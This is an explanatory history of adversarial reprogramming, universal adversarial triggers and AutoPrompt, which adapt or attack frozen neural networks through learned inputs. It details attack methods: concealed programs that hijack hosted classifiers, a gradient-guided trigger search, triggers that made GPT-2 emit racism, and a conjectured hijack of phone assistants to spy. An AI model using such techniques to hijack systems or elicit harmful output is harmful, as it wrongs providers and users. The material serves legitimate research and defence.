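# From adversarial reprogramming to prompt tuning and visual prompting

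## How a frozen network can be given a new task through its inputs

Model reprogramming, prompt tuning and visual prompting get a trained neural network to do a task it wasn't trained for by changing its inputs and leaving the network itself alone. For example, someone with a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can compute a pattern of pixels, place the same pattern around every image of some new kind, and map the classifier's answers to new labels. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) first demonstrated the procedure on image classifiers and presented it as an attack. Within a few years, other researchers were using the same procedure and close variants of it to adapt models for images, text and sound with little compute.

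### Two gradients

A network that classifies images is a function, f. Its input x is a list of numbers, the brightnesses of the pixels, and its output is a score for each class. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear operation. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

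Training sets the network's weights. The developer runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a small step against its entry lowers the loss, and many thousands of these steps produce a trained network. After that the weights usually don't change, so f is a fixed function, like the square root.

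The loss depends on the pixels as well as on the weights. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. This input gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel to raise or lower the loss while the weights stay fixed. Nearly all the methods in this history use the input gradient or an estimate of it.

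Searching for inputs that change a frozen network's output first became well known as a way to cause errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r that would make a network f assign a wrong label l to a correctly classified image x, so that f(x + r) = l. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and it was usually too slight for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image an ostrich.

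Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough to make a network misclassify an image. Their method computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had 1.6% error on the original images and 99% error when ε was a quarter of the range from black to white. They attributed this to small changes adding up across pixels. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, a shift of ε in each pixel can move the output by ε·m·n, which is large when n is large even if ε is tiny.

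Each of these changes has to be calculated separately for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) removed that limit by computing one faint pattern v per network such that f(x + v) differs from f(x) for most natural images x. On 50,000 images not used to compute them, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. However, v only causes errors. The network mostly assigns the altered images a few dominant labels, which provide no useful information.

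Reprogramming keeps the single pattern but changes the loss. The pattern is now trained to lower the network's error on a second task, so the network's outputs must vary with the new inputs. An attacker who makes an adversarial example either picks the output for that image or accepts any wrong one. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an attacker who reprograms a network need not know the right answer for a new input, because the network computes it.

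### The input map and the output map

The established way to give a trained network a new task is fine-tuning: a developer continues the training on examples of the new task and lets some or all of the weights move. The trainable part, as Chen (2022), in *Model Reprogramming*, notes, ranges from the last layer alone to the whole network. Either way the developer needs the weights and ends up with a different function. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, describe the alternative as fitting the task to the model instead of the model to the task. In symbols:

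new answer = output map( f( input map(x) ) )

Here x is an input of the new task and f is a frozen model, a trained network whose weights stay fixed during the adaptation. Training changes only the two maps, and sometimes only the first.

The input map converts an input x from the new task into a form that the frozen network f accepts, and adds the program, the learned part of the input that sets the new task. The program is the same for every x. In the original scheme, each small image from the new task sits in the centre of a larger one, and the program fills the border. The program can also be overlaid on the whole image.

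The output map turns the answer of f into an answer to the new task. For classifiers, this is usually a label mapping, which assigns the old classes to the new ones. In Chen's example, a photograph classifier is reused to diagnose autism from graphs of connections between brain regions. The classes tench, goldfish and hammerhead together stand for "autism", and another group stands for "no autism", though the class names have no relation to the diagnoses. The score of each diagnosis is the average probability of the classes assigned to it. Some researchers replace the fixed assignment with a small trainable layer. Chen also states that the basic scheme requires the new inputs to be no larger than the old ones and the new task to have no more classes than the old one.

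A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its first layer replaces each token with a vector called an embedding. Small gradient steps can adjust a pixel's brightness or an embedding, but not a token, because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Researchers therefore either search for a sequence of real tokens that works, called a hard prompt, or learn vectors directly and insert them among the text's embeddings, called a soft prompt. A soft prompt need not correspond to any words. The output map can be trivial for a model that generates text, since it may already produce the answer in the desired form.

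### Odd and even digits with a cat-and-dog classifier

Suppose the frozen model takes colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and has two classes, cat and dog. The new task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Each digit is an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

The input map places the digit in the middle of an otherwise empty photograph. With three colour values per pixel, the photograph has 150,528 numbers. The digit takes up 2,352 of them, and the remaining 148,176 form the program. Somebody chooses the output map once, so that "dog" means odd and "cat" means even.

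To learn the program, one runs labelled digits through the network, computes the loss on the renamed answers, and moves the border pixels a small step against the gradient of that loss with respect to them. The weights and the digits don't change. After many rounds the border is finished, and classifying a digit then only requires pasting it into the border, running the network once and renaming the result.

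A much smaller network shows how a border can do this. Suppose it has two ReLU neurons, A and B, and its score is the output of A minus the output of B minus 2. A positive score means dog and a negative score means cat. The digits 1, 2 and 3 produce the sums below at the two neurons. The program is a single border pixel with weight 10 at B and 0 at A, so setting it to −0.5 lowers the sum at B by 5 for every digit.

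| Digit | Sum at A | Sum at B | Result with the border pixel at 0 | Result with the border pixel at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 − 5 − 2 = −4, cat | 3 − 0 − 2 = 1, dog |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, cat | 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, cat |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, dog | 4 − 0 − 2 = 2, dog |

Without the program, the network gives 1 and 2 the same label, so renaming cat and dog cannot separate odd from even. The program makes B output zero, and the labels become dog, cat, dog, which the output map converts to odd, even, odd. Gradient descent can find this setting. With the usual two-class loss, the starting gradient for the border pixel, summed over the three digits, is about +12, so the first step lowers the pixel's value, and later steps keep lowering it until all three answers are right.

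In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) build a general theory on this division between the input map and the output map. The input map determines which patterns of old labels the new data can produce, and the output map can only rename those patterns. They prove that the error that remains even with unlimited data has exactly two parts. One comes from information that the old labels don't preserve, as when 1 and 2 are both classified as cat. The other arises when the permitted output maps don't include the right renaming.

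This reprogramming depends on the ReLU. If A and B passed on their sums unchanged, the border pixel would add the same amount to all three scores. Their order would stay 1, 2, 3 whatever the program, and no cut-off could separate 1 and 3 from 2. Elsayed and colleagues argue more generally that a program can push a linear model towards one class but cannot change how the model processes the rest of the input. Ordinary adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity, and they easily fooled Goodfellow's linear classifier of 3s and 7s.

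The silencing of B follows a construction by Englert and Lazić (2022) in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random weights, they sort the neurons into those that help with the new task and those that hinder it. They prove that if the network has no more hidden neurons than input values, some program leaves the first group alone and pushes down the sums of the second. For certain simple two-class tasks, accuracy then comes arbitrarily close to 100% as the input grows. The proof covers an idealised case, so only experiments can show whether a deep classifier trained on photographs has a good program for telling odd digits from even ones.

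### What the person who learns the program can see

All this assumed that the person computing the border could run backpropagation through the network, which security researchers call white-box access. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack broadly, as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries, and NIST places gray-box attacks in between. For reprogramming, a narrower distinction matters most, between access to the weights and gradients (white-box) and access to outputs only (black-box).

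Elsayed and colleagues assumed access to the network's parameters, which makes it possible to compute gradients. Gradients are needed to learn a program, but using it only requires submitting inputs. A program learned on a downloaded copy of a model should therefore also work on a service that hosts the same model, as long as the service doesn't alter the inputs.

When no copy of the model is available, the standard tool is zeroth-order optimisation, according to both Chen and *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026). One changes the program slightly in some direction, queries the model again, and estimates the slope of the loss from the difference. This takes many queries, because comparing two queries gives the slope along only one direction. For the cat-and-dog classifier, backpropagation gives the slopes for all 148,176 border values in one pass. A service may also return only the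 winning label, without probabilities, in which case most small changes to the program produce no visible difference. Soft prompts can't be used with a service that accepts only text, because there is no place to insert a vector.

### Attack or adaptation

The loss, the gradient and the finished border would be the same whether the owner of the cat-and-dog classifier wanted to sort digits or a stranger wanted to sort them at the owner's expense. Elsayed and colleagues considered the stranger's case. They imagined someone using a cloud photo service's image classifier to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups, and they thought it a greater danger that someone might use a model for a task its provider considers unethical. Chen describes the same optimisation as a remedy for people who have little data and can't afford to train their own model.

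The usual definitions do not distinguish attacks from adaptations by method either. NIST defines an attack on a system's integrity as interference that makes the system "misperform against its intended objectives", but does not specify whose intentions count. Hijacking means making a deployed model serve a task or goal that those entitled to direct it have not authorised. The same border of pixels can therefore go from being an adaptation to being a hijacking if the owner withdraws permission. The history that follows raises the questions of what makes a learned input an attack or an adaptation, and whether the provider who receives the input can see any of what makes the difference.

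## 2018: Adversarial reprogramming as an attack

Elsayed and two colleagues at Google Brain, Google's AI research division, introduced reprogramming in a June 2018 preprint and published a version with further experiments at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. They took six networks that already sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The networks came from the Inception and ResNet families of designs and label between 75.6% and 80.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers tried to make each network count squares, read handwritten digits and recognise small photographs from a different collection.

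### The program and its loss

For a network that takes images n pixels wide, the program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W holds one adjustable number for every colour value in the image, n × n × 3 in all. M is a mask of the same shape, with 0 where the new task's image will sit and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying the two entry by entry. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, the range of pixel values these networks take as input. In the centre, W ⊙ M is 0, so its tanh is also 0 and the program doesn't change the new image. In the border, an entry of 0.5 in W produces a pixel value of about 0.46, and an entry of 3 produces 0.995, almost the maximum. The mask is optional, and Elsayed and colleagues included it only to make the program's effect easier to see.

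The composite image that goes into the network is a plain sum,

X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the small image from the new task, padded with zeros to full size. The output map h_g is a fixed assignment of new labels to ImageNet classes, which nobody trains. Elsayed and colleagues used the first ten ImageNet classes for ten new labels, and they note that any other ten, or several classes per label, would also be possible. Training then searches for the W that minimises

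−log p( h_g(y) | X_adv ) + λ‖W‖²

Here y is the correct label of the new image, and p is the probability the network gives to the ImageNet class standing for y. If that probability is 0.9, the first term is about 0.1, and if it is 0.001, the term is about 6.9. The probabilities of all 1,000 classes add up to one, so lowering this term also suppresses the 990 classes that are not used in the new task. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of W, multiplied by a small constant λ (0.01 or 0.05 in most of the experiments). It keeps W from growing large just to fit quirks of the training examples. Elsayed and colleagues minimised the whole expression with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and reduced the step size as training went on.

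This loss has no equivalent of the small ε that kept perturbations hard to see in earlier attacks, because a reprogrammer may not need to hide the change from people. Elsayed and colleagues state that their attack does not have to be imperceptible, or even subtle, to succeed.

### Counting squares

The simplest task used images of 36 by 36 pixels, each containing one to ten white squares with black frames. Each square measures 9 by 9 pixels and sits at one of 16 positions on a grid. The network's input is 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. The small image takes up 3,888 of these, which leaves 264,315 learned values in the surrounding frame.

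The label "tench" stands for one square, "goldfish" for two, "white shark" for three, "tiger shark" for four and "ostrich" for ten.

Elsayed and colleagues trained one frame for each network. For Inception V3, this took 100,000 steps with 200 images per step. They then tested each frame on 100,000 images, and the networks gave the right count for 97.6% to 99.99% of them.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the task has so few possible images. One to ten squares can be arranged on 16 positions in only 58,650 ways, so the 100,000 test images must include repeats, and many of them probably also appeared in training. The experiment shows that a frame can make an animal classifier produce counts, but not that the frame works on images unlike those used to learn it.

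### Digits and small photographs

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allows that second test because it has separate training and test digits. Elsayed and colleagues placed each 28-by-28-pixel digit inside a learned frame and again used the first ten ImageNet classes as labels. Accuracy on the test digits was between 95.0% and 97.5%. For every network, this was within one percentage point of the accuracy on the training digits, so the frames had not just memorised their training examples.

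CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder. Test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 69.1%, where guessing would give 10%. Elsayed and colleagues compared this with the accuracy expected of a fully connected network, a simple design without the image-specific structure of Inception or ResNet. They could not tell whether the frame was too limited for the task or gradient descent had failed to find a better one.

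| Network | Counting squares (%) | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | MNIST with an untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 | 17.56 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 | 93.25 |

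### Why the network must be nonlinear

The two-neuron network with the border pixel needed its ReLUs, and Elsayed and colleagues give a short argument that no linear model will do. Put the new image x̃ and the program θ side by side in one long vector, and split the model's weights in the same way into v₁ and v₂. The model's score is then

v₁·x̃ + v₂·θ

The second term is the same number for every image, so the difference between the scores of two images a and b is v₁·(a − b), which doesn't depend on θ. With more than two classes, each class gets its own constant, but θ still doesn't change the weights on the image.

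In the first layer of a deep network, the program is just as limited. A neuron there computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called a bias, so with the program p added to the image it computes

w·(x̃ + p) + b = w·x̃ + (w·p + b)

which amounts to a change of bias. Image networks of this kind are convolutional, meaning that they slide the same small filter across the whole picture and use one bias for it everywhere. The program gives each position its own effective bias, so it adds settings that the original network didn't have. Where the filter lies entirely inside the digit, the program contributes nothing. Digit and frame first meet at the digit's edge and then in later layers, whose neurons draw on wider areas of the picture, and there the nonlinear steps let one alter the effect of the other.

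Elsayed and colleagues cite two earlier findings to make the result less surprising. The number of different output patterns a network can produce along a line through its input space can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Researchers had also trained networks to high accuracy while confining weight changes to a small subspace, and a program amounts to such a change. Neither finding guarantees a good program for any particular task.

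### Untrained, hardened and shuffled

To test whether the frame's success depended on what the network had already learned, Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on the same six designs with random weights. Four of the six stayed below 19% accuracy, and Inception V3 reached 45.4%. ResNet V2 50 was the exception at 93.3%, close to its trained counterpart.

They offered two explanations for the failures. The program may reuse features that the network learned from photographs, or the random weights may have been badly scaled, which would make the program hard to train. The result for ResNet V2 50 counts against the view that training the network is essential. Englert and Lazić later strengthened the second explanation. They set the normalisation layers of random networks to suitable values and then reached 72% to 92% accuracy on MNIST.

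A second control tested adversarial training, one of the most common defences against adversarial examples. This method mixes such examples into the training data so that the network learns to label them correctly. An Inception V3 trained this way still classified 97.52% of the test digits correctly once reprogrammed, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary one. One reason Elsayed and colleagues suggest is that adversarial training prepares a network for small changes, while a program can be large. Another is that it protects the network's answers on photographs of the original kind, which may do nothing for digits in a frame.

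In the published version, they also shuffled the pixels of the digits, which removed any resemblance to the photographs in ImageNet, and found that reprogramming was still possible. They concluded that transfer learning, the reuse of what a network learned on one task for another, doesn't fully explain the attack. This fits poorly with the preprint's suggestion that the programs worked because squares, digits and small photographs have enough structure in common with ImageNet. Together, the controls indicate that ImageNet training usually makes a network easier to reprogram, but they don't make clear why.

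### Small, faint and hidden programs

A provider could easily notice a program that appears as a frame around a digit, so Elsayed and colleagues tried programs that covered fewer pixels and programs limited to faint values. They also hid both the program and the new task's image inside an ordinary ImageNet photograph. All of these variants worked to a useful degree. In the hidden version, a person sees something close to a normal photograph, while the network's answer refers to a digit that the person can't make out. Shepherd, in a guest post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the concealed programs as nearly imperceptible.

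The test of the adversarially trained network used the ordinary frame at full strength rather than a hidden program, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would stop a program faint enough to resemble the small changes that such training teaches a network to resist.

### Text classifiers

Text needed another kind of program, because a small number can't be added to a word. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) learned a table that replaces each token of the new text with one from the target network's vocabulary, depending on that token and the two on either side. One table turned the surname Hong into "sport cremat substance university is off". A question classifier labelled this text "entity", the class that stood for Korean. With access to gradients (the white-box setting), they reached between 83.5% and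 99.7% accuracy in fifteen pairings of network and task. With access only to the predicted labels (the black-box setting), they trained the table by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and reached between 68.6% and 95.0%. To check whether the attack was worthwhile, they also trained a simple one-layer network directly on each new task. All fifteen white-box results and twelve of the fifteen black-box results beat this baseline.

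### Transfer learning or parasitic computing

The preprint and the published paper describe the relation to transfer learning differently. In the preprint's discussion, Elsayed and colleagues call reprogramming "a novel form of transfer learning" that modifies the inputs instead of retraining the last layer, as the usual method does. They add that it could make machine-learning systems easier to repurpose, more flexible, and more efficient, because several tasks would share the same computation. This is the first suggestion that the attack might be useful to people other than attackers. Others later took up the idea, and WARP (Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming), a 2021 method for language tasks, is named after the attack.

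The published version of "Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" calls transfer learning "very different" from reprogramming because transfer learning allows changes to the model's parameters, whereas an attacker typically can't alter the model and must work through the input alone. An attacker may also want a task whose data look nothing like the original data. Both points make reprogramming harder than transfer learning, but neither makes it hostile, since a model's owner may also choose to leave the weights unchanged.

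Elsayed and colleagues found a closer parallel in computer security. Parasitic computing exploits quirks of network communication protocols to make other people's machines solve a problem while they appear only to handle messages. A "weird machine" is a program that carefully crafted inputs can cause to run arbitrary code. Elsayed and colleagues count reprogramming as a form of parasitic computing and an example of a weird machine, with the reservation that the attacker gains no access to the computer running the neural network and can only apply the network's own computation to a different task.

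### The harms they foresaw

Theft of computation, as in the captcha example, was the most direct harm on their list. Once the program exists, the provider's machines do nearly all the work, but finding it takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10 on Inception V3, training ran for 300,000 steps of 300 images each, or 90 million passes through the network. An attacker with the weights and enough hardware for that could also run the network privately, or train a small digit classifier from scratch. Shepherd quotes Elsayed and colleagues' reply to their reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease". That seems fair as a description of the method, but their demonstrations don't include a task for which the theft would be worthwhile.

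Elsayed and colleagues thought that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory, might let an attacker do much more. Some of these networks can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker would then need inputs for only a few basic operations, such as raising a counter, lowering it, and moving to another part of the input when the counter reaches zero. The attacker could chain these operations to run a wide range of programs on the victim's hardware, such as one that mines cryptocurrency. Elsayed and colleagues did not test this conjecture on any recurrent networks. Neekhara and colleagues did reprogram recurrent text classifiers, but only from one classification task to another.

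The other harms don't depend on the price of computation. Besides unethical uses of a provider's model, Elsayed and colleagues imagined an attacker reprogramming a phone's digital assistant by exposing it to a crafted image or sound. Such an assistant has access to its user's email, calendar, social media accounts and credit cards, and they warned that it could become a spy or a spam bot. This attack would harm the user as well as the provider, and the attacker wouldn't have to submit the input personally.

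Early readers described the work both as an attack and as a form of transfer learning. VentureBeat's *Google Brain researchers demo method to hijack neural networks* (2018) mentions the attack in its headline and repeats the phrase about a novel form of transfer learning in its text. That October, *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, described reprogramming as transfer learning combined with the adversarial behaviour of deep networks.

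Security specialists soon recognised adversarial reprogramming as a threat. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists it among eleven kinds of deliberate attack and classes it as a breach of integrity and availability. The catalogue also records whether each attack violates the traditional technical notion of access or authorisation, and marks reprogramming as one that does not. It defines integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, which doesn't quite fit reprogramming because the network is left unchanged. The attacker sends inputs through an interface that the provider opened to them, and only the purpose of those inputs goes against the provider's wishes.

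## 2019–2020: From attack phrases to automatically found prompts

Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed text classifiers by replacing every word of the new text. Another approach is to keep the text and add a short fixed phrase to it, much as the learned border surrounds an image. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) presented a method of searching for phrases that make language systems fail. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same method to find phrases that make language models classify reviews and recall facts. Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh worked on both papers.

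### Swapping tokens with the help of a gradient

Nobody can try every phrase. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about 7 × 10²⁶ phrases of six tokens.

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way around this for attacks on single texts. An attacker can't change a token slightly, but can use the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if another token replaced it. One forward and one backward pass through the network give an estimate for every possible swap, while trial and error needs a forward pass for each. They applied this mainly to letters. Changing the last letter of "mood" to P in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday made a news classifier label the story science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence.

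Wallace and colleagues extended the method to one phrase shared by all inputs. They called such phrases universal adversarial triggers. The search runs as follows:

1. Put a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts and run them through the frozen model.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss with respect to the embedding at one position of the phrase.
3. For every token w in the vocabulary, estimate the change in loss from putting w there, (e_w − e_now) · g, where e_w is the embedding of w and e_now is the embedding of the current token.
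4. Put each of the most promising tokens into the phrase, run the model again, and measure the real loss.
5. Keep the best token, go on to the next position, and repeat the whole process with new batches until the phrase stops improving.

The product e_now · g is the same for every candidate, so ranking the tokens takes only one dot product per token, e_w · g. Ranking the entire vocabulary takes less computation than a single forward pass through any of the attacked models.

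Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers. The phrase currently has "the" at the position in question, the loss is 0.90, and g is (−0.3, 0.1). Replacing "the" with "plot" changes the embedding by (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), so the estimated change in loss is 1 × (−0.3) + 0 × 0.1 = −0.3. Replacing it with "clone" changes the embedding by (2, 1), so the estimated change in loss is 2 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.5.

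| Token | Embedding | Dot product with g | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| plot | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| clone | (3, 2) | −0.7 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The search keeps "plot" because its measured loss is lower, even though "clone" has the better estimate. The gradient describes the loss only near the current embedding, and "clone" is more than twice as far from it as "plot", so the search tests several candidates with real forward passes. Wallace and colleagues tested 20 candidates per position for most tasks and 100 for the language model GPT-2, and they report that testing more than one greatly improved the results. For some tasks they also kept several partial phrases at once, a technique called beam search.

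### What the triggers did

For a classifier, the search looks for the phrase a that minimises the average, over many texts t, of

−log p( ỹ | a, t )

where ỹ is one label that the attacker fixes in advance for all texts. On a small recurrent network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". With these three words in front, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express an opinion, since the search could otherwise have used those.

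The effect was stronger on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.46% to 0.15%. The accuracy of another model, which was not used in the search, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

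They also attacked systems that answer a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. The trigger contained the answer the attacker wanted. One trigger made the target model answer "new york" to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where", whatever the paragraph was about. They then searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce thirty racist statements they had written. Given the resulting nonsense phrase, the smallest GPT-2 produced explicit racism in 63 of 100 samples, and a model about three times larger did so in 58 of 100.

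"Nobody" succeeded because it has the strongest statistical association with the label "contradiction" of any word in SNLI's second sentences. The models had learned this association from their training data, and the search exploited it. Adding "no", another word strongly associated with that label, reduced accuracy to 2.26%, so the search was not necessary in this case.

### From a fixed wrong label to the right one

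Shin and colleagues wanted to measure what a language model had learned in its original training. Fine-tuning can't measure this, because the extra training may itself supply the knowledge. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models, which learn by filling in words removed from a text. To test such a model for a fact, one can give it a sentence like "Obama was born in" followed by a blank. However, the answer depends on the wording, and results from a poorly chosen prompt underestimate what the model has learned.

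*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of prompting, divides the method into a template, with one slot for the input and one for the answer, and a mapping from answers to labels. The template corresponds to the input map in reprogramming, and the mapping from answers to labels corresponds to the output map. In AutoPrompt, the template for a film review is the review, followed by a few trigger tokens, which are the program, and then a blank for the answer.

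The output map assigns several words to each label and adds up their probabilities at the blank. For RoBERTa, "marvelous" and "philanthrop" count towards positive, and "worse" and "incompetence" towards negative. To pick these words, Shin and colleagues train a small classifier on the vectors the model computes at the blank, use it to score the vector of every word in the vocabulary, and keep the highest-scoring words for each label. Elsayed and colleagues had assigned ImageNet classes to digits arbitrarily, but in AutoPrompt the choice matters a good deal. Going from one word per label to three raised sentiment accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the length of the trigger made little difference.

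AutoPrompt then searches for the phrase a that minimises the average of

−log p( y | t, a )

where y is the correct label of each text t. The attack's ỹ was the same for every text, so the best possible trigger would have made the model ignore the text. Here y varies, which is the same change of loss that separated reprogramming from universal image perturbations.

Shin and colleagues also needed labelled examples of every class, whereas Wallace and colleagues needed only positive reviews to find a phrase that turned their predictions negative. Most of the search stayed the same. AutoPrompt scores the vocabulary with the same dot product, with the sign flipped because it uses the gradient of the log-probability instead of the loss. But it starts from blanks instead of "the", tests candidates on a different batch from the one used to compute the gradient, keeps only the best candidate instead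 of using beam search, and returns the phrase that did best on held-out data.

### Results on sentiment and inference

The sentiment test uses film reviews from SST-2. The inference test uses SICK-E, whose sentence pairs have the same three labels as SNLI. In the standard version, 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, so Shin and colleagues also made a balanced three-way version and a two-way version without the neutral pairs. The linear probe in the table is a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's output vectors.

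| Test accuracy (%) | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 63.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 93.5 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 85.2 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 96.7 |
| SICK-E standard, BERT | – | 62.3 | 68.0 | 86.7 |
| SICK-E standard, RoBERTa | – | 65.0 | 72.6 | – |
| SICK-E three-way, BERT | – | 55.4 | 49.5 | 84.0 |
| SICK-E three-way, RoBERTa | – | 69.3 | 49.4 | – |
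| SICK-E two-way, BERT | – | 85.7 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| SICK-E two-way, RoBERTa | – | 87.3 | 91.1 | – |

The sentiment result for RoBERTa is impressive given that AutoPrompt adds five tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. The inference results are weaker than Shin and colleagues suggest. They describe AutoPrompt as comparable to fine-tuned BERT on the two-way task, but it scores 8 to 10 points lower. It beats the linear probe only on the three-way task, and on the standard version it scores only a few points higher than always answering "neutral".

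Fine-tuning loses some of its advantage when there is very little training data. After fixing a bug that had affected the published version, Shin and colleagues found that fine-tuning still did better on sentiment analysis, but AutoPrompt could do better on natural language inference. With only ten training examples, AutoPrompt had the higher average accuracy on inference.

### Recalling facts or learning them

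Shin and colleagues tested factual knowledge with LAMA, which covers 41 relations such as place of birth and official language. With hand-written prompts, BERT's first guess was right for 31.1% of the facts. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) had already raised this to 39.6% by collecting phrasings from existing text, paraphrasing them, and combining the answers from several prompts. AutoPrompt reached 43.3% with one prompt per relation. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

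That conclusion assumes that the search learned no facts. The training and test facts didn't overlap, and Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and the training answers out of the prompts. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed that these precautions weren't enough. They fitted a simple word-counting classifier to AutoPrompt's training facts, without any language model, and it answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly. For example, it learned that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. They also replaced BERT's input embeddings with random ones, and AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers.

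On the continent relation, for example, AutoPrompt improved BERT's accuracy from 25.4% to 70.4%, but Zhong and colleagues note that the answer is Antarctica in 72% of the examples. A prompt that made BERT always answer "Antarctica" would do about as well. Some of AutoPrompt's gain on LAMA may well be real recall, but its overall score isn't a reliable measure of what BERT knew beforehand. The SNLI triggers had a similar weakness, because the search that found them also exploited regularities in the dataset.

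Another experiment by Shin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave BERT a sentence stating a fact and asked it to extract the answer. With AutoPrompt's prompts, BERT was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a 2017 system trained for the task. They then falsified the sentences, for example by changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. BERT's accuracy fell to 56.4%, while the older system's barely changed, at 58.8%. Much of BERT's original accuracy had come from facts learned in pretraining rather than from the sentence.

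### Where AutoPrompt failed

On some relations, ordinary English worked much better. The model got 73.9% of answers right with the prompt "is the capital of", compared with 40.2% with AutoPrompt's replacement. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for capitals and that the search has trouble finding them.

Shin and colleagues also tried RTE, another inference test, and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance on them. The researchers do not conclude that BERT lacks these abilities, since the prompts may simply have been bad. When the training data was imbalanced, the search often just made the most common label more likely. They describe the search as sometimes brittle, and the sentiment experiments alone took two days on eight graphics processors. Restricting prompts to real tokens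 also lowers accuracy. *WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) reached 93.8% on SST-2's development set with one freely learned vector, compared with 91.2% for AutoPrompt.

### Prompts that people can't read

AutoPrompt's best sentiment prompt for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Its prompt for the position a sportsperson plays was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which does include words about sport. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) gives an odder example from OPT-1.3b, a model that writes text from left to right. For naming a place's continent, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better than "belongs to the continent of". If the paper's test facts were like LAMA's, the prompt's first word may just be the most common answer.

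These hard prompts look strange because the loss doesn't reward readable text. A search can also favor readability, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) did this for attacks, producing triggers that still worked but looked natural to people.

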